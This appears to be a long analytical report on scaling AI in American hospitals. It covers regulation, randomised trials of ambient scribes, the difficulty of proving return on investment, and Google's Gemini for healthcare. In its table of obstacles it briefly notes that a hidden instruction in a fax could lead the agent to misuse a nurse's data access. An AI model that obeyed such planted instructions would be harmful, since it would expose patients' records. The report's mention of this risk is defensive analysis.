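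In the study with real patients, doctors watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). They corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. In wide use, where nobody would be watching most conversations, that would mean 3,000 in every 100,000 needed to be stopped.

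### American and European rules

No single American regulator checks every AI tool before a hospital uses it. The closest thing to a general standard comes from the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Both the guidance and the certification that the two organisations announced as a later step are voluntary. A hospital can ignore the guidance without losing its accreditation, although a lawyer might well cite it after an accident.

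The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. Congress has exempted administrative software, as well as some tools that advise health professionals, provided the professional can review the basis for the advice and the tool doesn't analyse medical images. A scribe that only drafts notes and an agent that files prior authorisation requests therefore usually don't need FDA review, but a fracture detection tool does. The exemption for advice to professionals doesn't cover systems that give diagnoses directly to patients. Hospitals still need to test FDA-cleared tools locally, because the agency reviews the maker's evidence, not the tool's performance at each hospital.

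HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, applies as soon as a pilot uses a real patient record. A vendor that handles identifiable records for a hospital must sign a contract that limits how it uses them and requires it to protect them, and the hospital must assess the security risks. For payment tasks, including prior authorisation, the hospital must also limit the data to the minimum necessary. An agent that sends a patient's whole chart to a model to justify one back scan could break that rule.

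The European Union regulates more of this directly. Its medical device rules require an independent body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk, which adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Hospitals also have duties, including assigning trained people to oversee the system. The original deadline for AI in medical devices was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to as late as August 2028.

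### Whether "cost and complexity" understates the obstacle

In Google's infrastructure survey, 79% of respondents named a "security, governance, and operations" issue as a top challenge in scaling inference, while 64% named one in a category covering budget constraints and how a model fits into the wider IT system. The second category is close to the diagnosis in the November report, yet it came 15 points lower.

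The comparison is rough. "Operations" means running models reliably in production, which many people would call technical complexity, and a respondent who chose only operations would count towards the 79%. Broad categories also collect more answers than narrow ones. Google gives separate figures for security and cost management, and neither reaches 50%. Google also counted security and compliance among the hidden costs of AI, so a hospital that spends a year on safety checks could report the problem as cost, complexity or governance.

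"Cost and complexity" probably understates the obstacle for clinical tools. A hospital with unlimited money and perfectly connected systems would still have to find out how often a diagnostic agent is wrong about that hospital's patients, which takes cases, time and clinicians' attention. The phrase is fair for software that sorts invoices. Cost and complexity are only two of the reasons in the November report, so Google may also discuss governance there.

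### How fast hospitals should approve AI tools

Dyrda (2026) reports in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* that chief medical officers, chief nursing officers and chief medical information officers at major American health systems say investment in AI is outpacing strategic discipline, and that the gap is growing. These leaders have to supply the reviewers and trainers. A hospital that buys ten tools in a year needs ten local tests, and it will often ask the same few doctors and nurses to do them. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, is more optimistic and treats wide adoption as inevitable, but she still wants governance, validation and staff skills in place first.

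The opposing view is that slow review harms patients by withholding useful tools. The right comparison is with ordinary care, and *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* notes that diagnostic errors occur frequently in hospital medicine. Suppose a tool would catch one otherwise missed fracture in every 1,000 X-rays, and a health system takes 20,000 X-rays a month. In each month of review, doctors would then miss 20 fractures that the tool would have caught. Slow approval can also push doctors towards chatbots on their own phones, which the hospital can't check.

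This argument is strongest for tools that have good evidence from similar hospitals and whose mistakes staff can easily reverse. It is much weaker for an agent that changes records or advises patients directly, because a fast launch could do harm before anyone notices. The length of the review should depend on what harm the tool could do if it goes wrong.

Hospitals can also save time by expanding in stages. The health system could go from 30 doctors to 200 before expanding to 2,000. If those 200 doctors each wrote ten notes a day, they would write 50,000 in five weeks, and an error that occurs once in 5,000 notes would turn up about ten times. Staff would have a good chance of noticing it, as long as someone was collecting their reports.

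## Why it is hard to show that a pilot pays

A pilot can work well and still lose its funding. When the innovation fund runs out, the imaginary health system has to pay for its scribe every year, and the finance chief will ask which other costs will fall or which income will rise. The IT department usually pays for the tool, while the benefits appear in the clinics, in staff turnover or in patients' care, and nobody compares them with the tool's cost.

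Ambient scribes are the best test case because researchers have studied them in randomised trials. They save doctors some time, but saving time doesn't automatically produce a financial return.

### What ten minutes a day is worth

Suppose the scribe saves each of the 2,000 doctors ten minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that is about 73,000 hours a year, worth $8.8 million at $120 an hour. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) gives $99 as the price of the cheapest commercial scribes, presumably per user per month. At $100 a month per doctor, the health system would pay $2.4 million a year, so the scribe seems to return more than three dollars for each dollar spent.

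But the doctors are on salary, and they cost the same whether they finish at ten to six or at six. The $8.8 million doesn't appear in any account. The health system's finances improve only if the saved time has a further effect:

- **Less overtime.** Salaried doctors rarely get overtime pay, but clinic assistants may. If 500 assistants each go home ten minutes earlier, at $45 per overtime hour, the health system saves $825,000 a year.
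- **More visits.** Ten minutes is too short for most visits, so the clinic has to change its schedule to use the time. If each doctor sees 22 more patients a year at $80 a visit, revenue rises by $3.5 million, before the cost of the extra visits.
- **Fewer departures.** If replacing a doctor costs $500,000, preventing five departures a year covers the scribe's fee.

Savings from fewer departures may be the largest of the three, but they are almost impossible to prove. If 7% of the doctors leave in a normal year, that is 140 people, and chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about 11. A fall from 140 to 135 could easily be chance, so the scribe could pay for itself every year without the finance department being able to show it. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites an estimate that burnout among doctors costs the country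 $4.6 billion a year, mainly through turnover and absence. Some of that money is probably recoverable, but a hospital can't work out its own share from a national estimate.

Better care may not bring in any money. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital through 169 consultations, with and without a scribe. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and eye contact rose from 70% to 77% of the time. Patients got more attention, but the total time per patient hardly changed, so the hospital had no extra visits to bill.

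### Three randomised trials

Sucharitrak's literature search, which ended in June 2026, found three randomised trials of scribes. The largest, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors with Nabla's scribe cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster. The 23-second difference comes to just under eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, saved no clear amount of time.

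These averages include visits in which doctors left the scribe off. They used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved no time when it was off, it saved well over a minute per note when it was on. But a hospital that pays per user also pays for the visits in which doctors don't use the scribe.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the design of the second trial, which took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 participants got a scribe made by Abridge, but they started in three groups at different, randomly assigned times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The scribe cut time on notes by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The share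 of participants with high work exhaustion was 56% without the scribe and 35% with it.

The saving in after-hours work is much less certain. The first estimate was 30 minutes a day, but it fell to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. They traced these extreme values to how they had converted the records to a standard eight-hour day. The saving in time on notes held up under a similar check.

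In the third trial, *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at Duke University try two unnamed scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, and one scribe saved three minutes more a day than the other. But nobody was assigned to work without a scribe, so the trial is much better evidence of how the two products compare than of what either is worth. The periods lasted about a month each, with no break between them, and included holidays, as Dr. Jayne (2026) points out in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*.

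| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Two scribes and a usual-care group, two months | Staggered random start, 24 weeks | Two scribes in random order, about a month each |
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 160, with surveys from 136 |
| Tool | DAX Copilot, Nabla | Abridge | Two unnamed scribes |
| Time on notes | Nabla 9.5% less than usual care, DAX no clear change | About 22 minutes less a day | 3 minutes less a day with one scribe than the other |
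| Burnout | Scores about 7% better with either scribe | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale | Lower with both scribes |
| Errors | Clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", one mild safety event | Average accuracy rating of 4.44 out of 5 | Five participants with moderate safety concerns |
| Cost | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |

The last row is a problem for a finance chief because the trials weren't designed to show whether a scribe pays for itself. They give fairly good evidence that scribes make doctors' work less exhausting and some evidence that scribes save time. UCLA Health itself calls for longer studies at several institutions to measure effects on costs and quality of care.

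### Why uncontrolled studies look better

Most hospitals judge a pilot by comparing the same doctors before and after. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) reports that burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Reynolds reports in the trade magazine *Medical Economics* that surveys in another pilot, at Mass General Brigham, showed a 22 percentage point drop in burnout.

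In the UCLA trial, doctors with no scribe improved by 18 seconds, so more than two-fifths of the 41 seconds that Nabla appeared to save had nothing to do with the tool. Those doctors may have written shorter notes because they knew that researchers were timing them, or because the trial ran into the Christmas holidays. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited Nabla with all 41 seconds.

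Relying on volunteers makes the problem worse. The University of Chicago advertised its scribe pilot by email and at department meetings, and required participants to complete an hour of training (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*). Doctors who sign up for that probably like new technology or badly need help with their notes. Those who need help may have joined in an unusually bad month, and would have felt somewhat better a month later even without the tool. Doctors who dislike the tool also tend to drop out before the final survey.

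Randomisation doesn't fully remove this problem. The Wisconsin trial accepted only people willing to use the technology, and the Duke trial took the first 160 people who returned a survey. The Duke researchers also offered more training to participants who used the scribes little, or asked if they wanted to withdraw. Even a fair comparison among volunteers can't show what the imaginary health system's more reluctant doctors will gain. Volunteers could also make a scribe look worse than it is because, as the Duke researchers suggest, keen users of technology may already have found ways to write notes quickly.

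Novelty could also inflate results. A survey after 30 days reaches people while the tool is still new and the vendor's trainers are still available to help. In Wisconsin, though, the effect on burnout and fulfilment didn't change noticeably during the trial, which is some evidence that novelty isn't the main explanation, at least for the first few months.

Users tend to overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study of a pilot in one medical group, frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, according to software logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. But most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. Burnout did not change significantly. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) found that the vast majority of doctors thought they were saving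 time, but measured savings were largest for those who had spent relatively long on documentation before.

Headline claims need even more care. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that scribe users closed patients' charts up to 39% faster. "Up to" usually means the best result in any group. The time until a chart is closed also includes hours when nobody is working on it. A doctor who finishes a note at 5 p.m. instead of 8 the next morning closes the chart 15 hours sooner, even if writing it takes just as long. UW Health reports in its press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* that documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day, but the trial found a reduction of 22 minutes. The 30-minute figure matches the fragile estimate for after-hours work.

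Nabla announced the UCLA result under the title *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025). The title is accurate, but a buyer reading it might expect a gain larger than 23 seconds a note.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 systematic review, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low certainty. Its prediction interval for burnout, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, includes no effect. A hospital could therefore copy a successful pilot faithfully and see no improvement in burnout.

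### Where scribes have brought in money

The best evidence on revenue is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a study of five American institutions that Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2026. It compared 1,809 clinicians who had adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who hadn't, but it wasn't randomised, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour day, which TechTarget contrasts with claims that scribes save about an hour a day.

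Adopters also saw about half a patient more each week, which raised revenue by $167 a month per clinician, or a little under $80 per extra visit, Healthcare Dive reports. The scribe saved a doctor with five clinic days about 80 minutes a week. If a visit lasts 30 minutes, the extra half-visit used only 15 of those minutes, so most of the saved time went to other work or to going home earlier.

In the imaginary health system, the extra visits bring in $167 a month, which is more than a $100 fee, but they also need rooms, assistants and supplies. If those cost half of the revenue, only about $84 is left, and the scribe loses money unless it helps in some other way. A health system whose clinics are already short of rooms might not be able to add the visits at all.

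Heavy users gained more, and only 32% of adopters used the scribe for at least half of their notes. Pushing everyone to use it more may work, but doctors will also use the scribe more often if it suits them, so light users who were pushed might not gain as much as the heavy users did.

Emergency departments seem to get no extra visits from using scribes. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* describes a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits, in which AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3 minutes, but neither increased the number of patients doctors saw per hour. Emergency doctors can't book another patient for the end of the day, so it isn't surprising that the saved time didn't lead to more visits.

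The clearest saving comes from UW Health, which had been paying for virtual scribes, people who write a doctor's notes remotely. Afshar and Baumann report that after it rolled out the AI scribe, the number of clinicians with a virtual scribe fell from 250 to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave one up. This saving can be checked against invoices, so it is much stronger evidence than an estimate of what doctors' time is worth. But a hospital can save this way only if it already has human scribes, and in the emergency study doctors had one in just 8% of visits.

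### A provider's gain can be a payer's cost

The $167 a month comes from payers and patients. They may get good value for it if the extra visits let people see a doctor sooner. But it still increases healthcare spending, and an insurer would not count it as a saving from AI.

Scribes could also raise the price of some visits. American payers generally pay doctors more for a complex visit than for a simple one, and the note has to justify the level billed. A tired doctor who treats three problems may write down only one, so a scribe that records all three can support a higher charge. The health system's 2,000 doctors have 4.4 million visits a year at ten a day. If 1% of those visits move up to a level that pays $40 more, the health system gains about $1.8 million a year, and payers and patients pay that much more.

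The higher bill may be accurate, because the doctor did the work and had been charging too little for it. It could also come from a note padded with problems the doctor barely discussed. Payers can't easily tell the two apart from the bill, and are likely to respond with audits or lower rates, which would reduce the gain over time.

This second route has less support than the first. In Wisconsin, professional coders rated how well the diagnosis codes matched the documentation, giving notes written with the scribe 6.87 out of 10 and other notes 5.94. This result shows better accuracy but not higher billing, because better-matched codes can raise or lower a bill.

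The business case for a scribe also depends on how the provider is paid. A provider that gets a fixed sum per patient earns nothing from an extra visit, and an organisation that is both insurer and provider would partly be billing itself. A scribe that has the same effect on doctors at two hospitals can therefore have a good business case at only one of them.

### What Deloitte found about proving value

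In spring 2026, Deloitte surveyed 64 American healthcare finance leaders, half from large health systems and half from large health plans. It classed 44% of their organisations as "AI scalers", meaning that more than a third of the generative AI projects they had launched in two years had been deployed at scale. Only 18% of the scalers, compared with 31% of the other organisations, said they consistently measured AI's effect on revenue or costs, with a defined starting point and someone responsible for each measure.

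About 5 of 28 scalers measured AI consistently, compared with about 11 of 36 others. Chance could easily explain a gap between such small groups, so it doesn't show that organisations get worse at measuring AI as they use more of it. It is safer to conclude that about three-quarters of all the finance leaders lacked consistent measurement. Even so, 85% of the scalers expected AI to break even in under five years.

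Deloitte suggests that measurement is difficult because several teams may influence the same result, the starting point may shift, and benefits may be indirect or slow. Suppose a hospital's prior authorisation agent starts work in January, and by December payers are refusing 9% of requests instead of 12%. In the same year, the hospital hired two experienced nurses and its largest payer dropped the approval requirement for several scans. The finance department can see the three-point improvement but cannot tell how much of it the agent caused. Even so, 68% of the scalers relied mainly on before-and-after comparisons for at least some projects. Costs that vary with use make this harder, because the hospital then has to estimate costs as well as benefits.

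Deloitte proposes a "value ledger" for each use of AI, which records the expected source of value, the starting point, the person responsible, the measure of consumption and the review dates. Deloitte sells this sort of advice, but the idea is sensible and a hospital can keep the ledger in a spreadsheet. Deloitte also recommends separating benefits that are directly due to AI from those to which AI contributed, and from those that have not yet saved or earned money. In the scribe example, the $8.8 million belongs in the last group.

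For the companion study, Deloitte used generative AI, with human checks, to sort 17,622 press releases and newsroom articles from 62 health systems and health plans by theme. Accounts of demonstrated value from technology rose from 9% of the coverage in 2023 to 19% in 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Healthcare’s widening AI ROI gap*. Accounts of expected value remained more common, at roughly 35% to 45%. When organisations did describe demonstrated value, they more often reported better operations or care than lower costs or higher revenue.

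Press releases are a poor measure of how often AI pays, since hospitals seldom issue one about a tool that lost money. That bias should inflate the share of items in which organisations reported value they had already obtained, yet the share was only 19%.

Some hospitals do give large figures. Boston Children's Hospital reports more than $7 million in "redeployed labor savings" from about 60,000 hours, or about $117 an hour, according to Becker's Payer Issues. "Redeployed" suggests that the staff stayed on the payroll and did other work. That work may well have been valuable, but this is the same kind of figure as the $8.8 million. Mount Sinai in New York expects its AI projects to improve its bottom line by about $50 million in 2026, which is a much stronger claim because it could eventually be checked against the hospital's accounts.

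### Why Google's executives report rising returns

By contrast, Parker reports that 84% of executives in Google's 2026 survey across industries said they were seeing increasing financial returns from AI. In Google's 2025 healthcare survey, 73% of respondents reported a return on investment. Both results can be consistent with Deloitte's findings, for several reasons.

Google asked executives what return they saw, while Deloitte asked finance leaders whether they measured it. An executive can sincerely report a return that the finance department has never calculated. The samples also differ, because the 84% figure covers all industries and the 73% figure excludes organisations with no generative AI in production.

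Returns can also be "increasing" while a hospital loses money. A hospital that spent $1 million on AI in each of two years, and got back $500,000 in the first and $800,000 in the second, would have increasing returns but a total loss of $700,000.

The broadest difference is in what counts as a return. Executives in the 2026 survey most often named faster strategic decisions and greater workforce capacity as measurable effects. Both could lead to financial gains, but neither is one. Parker's healthcare example is an assistant at the insurer and provider Highmark Health that "delivered $27.9 million in value" in 2025 by automating research and helping staff find information. Unless Highmark spent $27.9 million less or earned that much more, this too is an estimate of what saved time is worth.

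In Google Cloud's healthcare survey, among 161 executives whose organisations used AI agents, no more than 34% reported a return from any single type of agent, well below the overall figure of 73%. An organisation needs only one successful project to report a return, so the overall figure will always be higher than the figure for a typical project.

Other answers are hard to believe. Of the healthcare and life sciences executives who said generative AI had raised productivity, a third said employees' productivity had at least doubled. In the UCLA trial, the better of two AI scribes cut note-writing time by less than a tenth. It is unlikely that many hospitals now get twice as much work from their staff, though the executives may be thinking of a few tasks that AI did transform.

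### When a pilot should end

One reason to run a pilot is to find out whether a tool works, so a pilot that stops is not necessarily a failure. Suppose the health system pilots ten tools at $100,000 each, scaling any one of them would cost $2.4 million a year, and three turn out to be worth scaling. The pilots cost $1 million, and stopping the other seven tools avoids spending $16.8 million a year. A survey that treated every unscaled pilot as stuck would count those seven good decisions as failures.

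Deloitte found that organisations had scaled roughly a third of recent projects, still had a third in pilots or limited use, and had paused or abandoned the rest. Stopping those projects may be a sign of good management. The projects still in pilots or limited use are more worrying if they include pilots that organisations lack the evidence to expand but are unwilling to close, since these continue to use money and frustrate doctors. Deloitte advises health systems to set timelines and measures for pilots and to scrap any whose value they can't show.

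The risk in that advice is that a small pilot can easily miss a real benefit. With about 79 doctors in each group, the UCLA trial measured Nabla's 9.5% saving to within about eight percentage points either way. A pilot comparing 30 doctors with 30 others who varied as much would have a margin of about 12 points, and about two times in three it would fail to distinguish a true saving of 9.5% from chance. A hospital that stopped using the tool on that evidence would usually be giving up something that worked. It would do better to extend the pilot, add more doctors or rely on larger trials from similar hospitals.

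The choice of measure can also decide whether a pilot counts as a success. After the UCLA trial, a hospital would have dropped DAX if it was judging by time saved but kept it if it was judging by burnout, since burnout scores improved about as much as with Nabla. RheumNow quotes Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the *JAMA* study, as saying that the reduction in documentation time is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in burnout. A health system that mainly wants to keep its doctors might therefore reasonably pay for a scribe that saves them no time. It should choose its measure before the pilot starts. The Wisconsin trial had twelve main and secondary outcomes, and a manager who waits for the results before choosing from a list of that length can nearly always find one that improved.

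## What organisations that scaled did, and whether one platform is the answer

The large healthcare organisations that Google presents as successes have mostly scaled AI in offices and call centres, with strong backing from top management. It is much less clear that using a single platform is why they succeeded. The figures on their results come from Google or the organisations themselves, and none compares staff who had a tool with staff who didn't.

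### Humana, Highmark and HCA

Humana, a large American insurer, uses a tool called Agent Assist in its call centres to summarise each call as it happens and bring up the customer's benefits, so employees spend less time searching. Humana (2026) announced in February that it has more than 20,000 call centre employees, who handle up to 80 million calls a year. They started using the tool in October 2025, and Humana planned to finish the rollout during 2026.

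The 80 million figure is the total number of calls, not the number in which Agent Assist helped. Gupta told theCUBE in March that the tool "is handling 80 million calls annually", but people handle those calls, and the tool probably wasn't available to all of them yet.

Call centres are one of the easier places to measure AI's effects because they routinely record call lengths. Each Humana employee takes about 4,000 calls a year, so saving 30 seconds per call would free about 670,000 hours across the company. Humana introduced the tool in stages, so it could have compared employees who had it with those still waiting, but its announcement includes no such comparison. According to HealthLeaders' investor commentary *How investors may respond to Humana launching AI Agent Assist* (2026), any financial effect is likely to be gradual and hard to isolate.

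Humana hasn't relied on one supplier either. An undated IBM case study describes Humana's automated phone line, built on IBM's Watson software, which answers healthcare providers' questions about patients' coverage. The line takes more than 7,000 calls per business day, and callers finish in about two minutes without waiting for an employee.

Gupta writes that prompts to Sidekick, Highmark Health's AI assistant for employees, rose from 1 million to more than 6 million in just over a year, and that Highmark now has 74 uses for it, 31 more than a year earlier. Her examples include simulated focus groups, search inside the company's own applications and first drafts of research protocols. A mistake in this kind of work seldom harms a patient directly, so Highmark could expand without testing each use as a hospital would test a diagnostic tool.

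The $27.9 million in value for 2025 mentioned earlier came from Sidekick. Gupta calls it a "calculated" value in her blog post. In the interview with theCUBE, she called it ROI, and the host described it as staff time. Calculating ROI requires a cost, and neither the post nor the interview gives one. If Highmark's staff entered all 6 million prompts in 2025, the value comes to about $4.65 per prompt, or a little under five minutes of work at $60 an hour, which is believable as an estimate of time saved.

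The hospital group HCA Healthcare is the most clinical of the three examples and has the fewest figures. Gupta told theCUBE that nurses helped design a tool for handing patients over at the end of a shift, but didn't say how many nurses use it or whether handovers have become safer. (The transcript names the customer as "Etsy", almost certainly a mishearing of HCA.) Gupta also said that Google places its own engineers in customers' teams. That probably helps a lot, so a hospital that adopts the software without the engineers may get a worse result.

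These organisations also changed who was in charge of AI. Axios (2025) reported that Highmark and Hackensack Meridian, a New Jersey health system, had stopped treating AI tools as departmental projects and made them part of their core business strategy. Hackensack's chief AI officer reports partly to the chief executive, and the board oversees the work. A manager with that backing can get the IT, legal and nursing departments to work on the same tool at the same time, which a doctor running a pilot usually can't.

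Most of these examples fit the wider pattern in 2026. AI agents were the main topic at that year's HIMSS conference, but "not on the clinical side", according to Bruce and Jeffries in *The buzz at HIMSS 2026*. The examples are therefore better evidence of how to scale an office assistant than of how to scale a tool that advises doctors.

### A hospital that uses Microsoft, and one that gave up a tool

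Tampa General Hospital in Florida uses Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot. Its chief digital officer, Scott Arnold, said the return came from spending less on turnover and recruiting, and that faster notes had not led to more visits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Healthcare players refine their AI and tech strategies*. This is a customer's own account, but it is plausible given the trial evidence on exhaustion.

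MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is the best-known example of a hospital that abandoned an AI tool. It began work with IBM in 2012 on a Watson-based tool to advise on cancer treatment, and had shelved it by early 2017 after spending about $62 million, according to a University of Texas System audit. The tool worked with the hospital's old record system but not with Epic, which the hospital adopted in 2016. The auditors also criticised how the hospital had bought the work, so integration was only part of the problem.

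Today's language models are far better than Watson and could read most of the notes it had trouble with, but they still need a working connection to the records. A hospital that plans to replace its EHR within a few years should find out how the switch will affect any AI tool before buying it.

### What Google's survey associates with accelerating returns

In Google Cloud's 2026 ROI survey, 26% of executives said their financial returns from AI were accelerating. Google calls their organisations "AI ROI Leaders" and reports three practices that are more common among them.

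| Practice | Accelerating returns | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely clear" ownership and decision-making authority for AI agent projects | 48% | 27% |
| Continuous AI training that is part of the job and required | 38% | 18% |
| AI embedded in core processes, or enabling new business models or revenue | 48% | 27% |

The gaps are too large to be chance, although they cover all industries, not just healthcare. The practices are also far from guaranteeing success. The training figures imply that about 43% of organisations that required training, as Google advises, reported accelerating returns, compared with 21% of those that didn't.

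Google presents the practices as "strategies that you can follow", which implies that they cause the returns. There are several other explanations:

- **Returns may come first.** A company that makes money from AI has more to spend on training and more reason to build AI into its main business.
- **Good management may produce both.** A well-run company is likely to have clear ownership of its projects and to choose better projects.
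- **The same executive answered every question.** Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may rate both the company's training and its returns generously. Only 21% of respondents said that they judge AI mainly by direct financial outcomes, so many of the reported returns are probably impressions.
- **One practice overlaps with the result.** An executive whose company earns new revenue from AI could tick the last row of the table for that reason alone.

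Google may also have asked about other practices that made no difference and left them out of the report. To test the advice properly, a hospital group could introduce required training at ten hospitals in random order and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting, much as the Wisconsin trial did with its scribe.

All three practices are sensible anyway, and clear ownership costs almost nothing. Maneesh Goyal, chief operating officer of Mayo Clinic Platform, gives similar advice in an interview with TahawulTech. He argues that success depends less on algorithms than on redesigning clinical work and measuring the results carefully. His emphasis on the hospital's own work is more notable because his organisation also sells a platform.

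### What Gemini for healthcare does

Gemini for healthcare adds medical features to Google's general-purpose Gemini agent. Its main parts are connectors, which link it to other systems, and "skills", which are written instructions for jobs with several steps. Five skills come ready-made, and customers can write their own, Constantin (2026), in *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’*, reports. Staff would use it for the MRI request from earlier roughly as follows:

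1. A nurse asks the agent to prepare the request. The agent reads the patient's records in Epic or Oracle Health and, where the hospital has connected them, other systems.
2. It combines the records into one summary and flags gaps and conflicts, such as two lists of medicines that disagree.
3. It compares the evidence in the chart with the payer's policy and points out missing documents.
4. It cites a source for each finding, and the nurse checks the file before it goes to the payer.
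5. If the payer also uses the product, its agent compares the request with the medical policy and organises the evidence for a human reviewer.
6. If the payer refuses, the provider's agent can draft an appeal.
7. A nurse or doctor enters the outcome in the EHR.

The steps for prior authorisation follow HelenTech's *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), a Japanese account of the launch. Other skills prepare a chart before an appointment or estimate what a patient will owe, showing each step of the calculation.

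The preview is open only in the United States. Besides Northwell, HCA and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, the launch customers are Highmark, Hartford HealthCare, Stanford School of Medicine and Optum, a health services company. Google plans to support a third EHR, from NextGen Healthcare, in the coming months. A hospital that uses any other EHR would have to wait or build its own connection.

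Each of the main features addresses an obstacle to scaling, but none removes it completely.

| Obstacle | Feature | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable running costs | Simple tasks go to cheaper models, and customers pay per seat or by use | Difficult cases still take more steps |
| Disconnected systems | Ready-made connectors to records, billing and guidelines | Staff enter changes by hand, and local codes still need translating |
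| Unsafe access to data | Connectors keep each user's existing permissions | A hidden instruction in a fax could still misuse what the nurse is allowed to see |
| Errors | A source for each finding, and a person who checks it | Checking takes time, and citations don't reveal what the agent missed |
| Dependence on Google | Agents from partners, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI | The hospital's own skills and rules still run on Google's platform |

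No measured results yet support any of these features in Gemini for healthcare. By early December the product had been in preview for less than a month, and the customers Gioino interviewed described the problems they hoped it would solve. Karen Hanlon, Highmark's president, said that when clinicians were asked what the company should fix after prior authorisation, they told it to just keep working on prior authorisation.

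Northwell's fight against insurers' denials would make a very good test. D'Angelo told Gioino that about 400 employees do nothing but contest these denials, and that they overturn more than 90% of them. If each employee costs $80,000 a year, the department costs $32 million. If the agent let Northwell do the same work with 300 people, payroll would fall by $8 million, and Northwell could compare that saving directly with Google's bill.

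The saving for healthcare as a whole could be smaller, because providers may appeal more often when appeals take less work to write. Payers would then need more reviewers or more AI to answer them, and both sides could end up paying Google for agents that work against each other. The best outcome would be for a provider's agent to find the missing physiotherapy letter before the provider sends the first request, so that no appeal is needed.

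Kurian writes that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week "manually reconciling information", but HelenTech traces the figure to a 2024 survey by Google Cloud and The Harris Poll and describes it as time spent on medical records and administrative work in general. Much of that time presumably goes on writing notes, so a product that only gathers information could save just part of it.

### Other ways to buy or build AI

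A hospital can get AI in several other ways, and most large ones will probably combine them.

| | Cost control | Integration work | Choice of model | Dependence on one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform across systems | One bill and one place to set limits | Less for common systems, but local work remains | Several companies' models, in Google's case | High |
| AI built into the EHR | Simple if included in the contract, but hard to compare with rivals | Least for data inside the EHR, more for payers' systems | The EHR vendor usually decides | High, with a supplier the hospital already depends on |
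| Separate specialist tools | A clear price for each tool, but many contracts | Most, because each tool needs its own connections | Each vendor decides | Low for any one tool |
| In-house development | Mostly salaries and computing, which the hospital controls | The hospital does all of it, for its own setup | Free | Low, but high dependence on a few engineers |

AI built into the EHR is the easiest choice for many hospitals. The data are already there, doctors don't have to open another program, and the EHR vendor can let its own agents change records. Forrester's *HIMSS26* reports that Epic previewed Agent Factory at the 2026 conference, which lets health systems build, run and monitor agents inside the EHR. For a task that mostly uses the chart, such as summarising it before a visit, a separate platform would have to be clearly better to justify another contract.

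A hospital that chooses its EHR vendor's AI may still depend on a big technology company. Google Cloud (2025) announced that the search and summary tool in MEDITECH's EHR uses Google's technology. A hospital using that tool depends on Google through MEDITECH, and may have no say if Google changes the model.

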